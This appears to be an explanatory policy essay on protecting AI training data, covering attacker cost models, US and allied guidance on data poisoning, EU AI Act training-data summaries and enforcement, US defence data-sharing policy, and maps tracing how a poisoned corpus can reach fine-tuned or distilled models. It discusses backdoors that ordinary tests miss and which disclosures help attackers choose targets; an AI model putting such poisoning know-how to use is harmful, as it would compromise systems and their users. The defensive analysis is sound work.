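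Training data make a poor secret key. A good cryptographic key is random, so knowing similar keys doesn't help an attacker, but a similar data set may be nearly as useful as the original. Replacing a data set can also take years, whereas changing a key takes seconds, so one theft can do lasting damage to a system that is safe only while its data stay secret.

This doesn't make secrecy worthless. Suppose an attacker gains G from a success and loses L if the attack fails and gives them away. An attack with probability *s* of success is worth attempting only if

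s > L / (G + L).

If an attacker would lose three times as much from a failure as they would gain from a success, they need to expect a success rate above 75 percent. Secrecy can stop such an attacker just by making the chance of success hard to estimate. Richards and colleagues assume an attacker like this, with one opportunity and a minimum success rate, though they also developed a method that makes the results more predictable. A spammer loses almost nothing from a failure, so secrecy hardly deters them.

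Raff and colleagues define risk as the probability of an attack multiplied by its cost, so if a successful attack would cost $50 million and secrecy lowers its yearly probability from 4 to 3 percent, secrecy is worth up to $500,000 a year. Secrecy therefore makes sense for data that are hard to replace and systems that outsiders can't query. It makes much less sense for ordinary photographs used by a system that anyone can query through a public website.

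### Official advice and disclosure rules

The American and allied guidance usefully covers both theft and poisoning, but some of its advice against poisoning looks doubtful. It recommends adding clean data to "outnumber" the poisoned examples when there are few of them. In experiments published five months later, Souly and colleagues found that adding clean data hardly changed the number of poisoned documents needed for a simple backdoor. The guidance also suggests that a sudden change in a model's performance is more likely to mean an attack, and a gradual one natural drift, but a backdoor may cause no change until someone uses it.

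When an organisation uses a model built by someone else, the agencies want the developer to explain where the training data came from and certify that it contained no *known* compromised data. Developers can easily certify this because so few people look for poisoned data. The agencies also advise organisations not to use web-crawled data if they lack the resources to check it properly, at least until better safeguards exist. Few organisations can check Common Crawl, so this advice would rule out most open text corpora.

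The European Union requires public disclosure instead, mainly so that copyright holders and others can enforce their rights. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) asks providers of general-purpose models to name large public data sets and, where possible, link to them. Providers that crawl the web themselves must list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content. Small companies can list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Providers don't have to disclose the exact mixture of data, and they can give the amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle one running from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. If they obtained a private data set without a commercial licence, they need to name it only if it is publicly known.

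Compliance began slowly. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only five summaries by 12 January 2026, none of them from a major provider. The number has since risen to at least 80. Since enforcement began in August 2026, a provider that breaks the rule has risked a fine of €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

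Later that month, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information, a step that comes before any formal proceedings. One set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries nor taken part in informal talks, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The article gives their date as 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's firm represents model providers, so he may have seen the letters. The Commission is also considering stronger rules, and a consultation that closed on 3 November raised possible new duties to keep records and allow independent audits, according to Slaughter and May's *EU Consults On Copyright Landscape In The Age Of Generative AI* (2026).

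Europe's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to have protection against data poisoning where appropriate. But Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the EU has postponed the rules for such systems to 2 December 2027, or to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The act doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes.

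US defence policy favours sharing data within the department. In a memorandum of May 2021, Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks ordered the department's branches to maximise data sharing and called all their data a resource for the whole department. The department's AI strategy of January 2026 went further by requiring officials to justify refusing any data request from its central AI office. Comiter wanted the opposite default for critical systems, with a written justification for every decision to share.

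The department can reduce the conflict by sharing data only with people who have a security clearance and a valid reason to use it. This makes theft less likely, but it doesn't reduce the number of systems that one theft would expose. Access rules also can't protect against a cleared employee who has permission to change the data.

European disclosure conflicts less with American secrecy than it seems to, because a summary names data sets without releasing private ones. An attacker learns almost nothing new from hearing that a developer used Common Crawl. A list of domains is more useful for choosing which websites to poison, but the largest sites are often among the hardest to take over. The exact version and filters would help an attacker more, because they would make it possible to rehearse the attack. But a customer needs the same details to find out whether a poisoned page reached a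 model. Developers could give these details to regulators and important customers in confidence.

### Maps of shared dependence

Comiter's map of which systems use which data requires some secret information, but the map needn't be public. He wanted it in a response plan that also sets out how to replace or retrain the exposed systems.

A list of each system's training data sets is not enough to trace which systems a poisoned data set could affect. Suppose systems A and B are trained on the same corpus, a developer makes C by fine-tuning A, and D is trained on text generated by B. If someone poisons the corpus, only A and B will be listed as using it, but the poison might also have reached C and D. Administrators have to follow every link from the corpus, including links through other models.

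The European summaries record some of these links. A provider that modifies someone else's general-purpose model must name that model, and a provider that trains on text from another model must usually name that model too. But the section on synthetic data excludes the use of a model to clean or enrich existing data, so two developers that clean their web pages with the same model may not have to report it. An older model's own links can also go unrecorded, because models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 don't need a summary until August 2027.

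Lohn considers it "virtually impossible" to trace everyone who has shaped a system's components. In his example of a language model, nearly a thousand people had contributed to just one of the code libraries. He recommends that defence and intelligence agencies keep a shorter list of the most critical shared resources, and that the government check these and offer them from a trusted source. This is more realistic than tracing every contributor, though the trusted source would become an attractive target.

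Even a complete map shows only where a problem might have spread. In the example, A's developer might have filtered out the poison, or the fine-tuning might have removed it from C. Administrators would still have to test each system, and ordinary tests miss backdoors. After a theft, the systems may contain nothing to find, but the map would show which ones need closer monitoring or replacement.

A map of which systems use which data sets saves time only after somebody notices a breach, and Comiter expected that a careful thief might go unnoticed. The map may therefore be most useful before an attack. If it shows that thirty systems depend on one data set and two on another, the organisation knows which data set to guard first and where a separate one would help most. The same information would help an attacker choose a target, so the map needs at least as much protection as the data.
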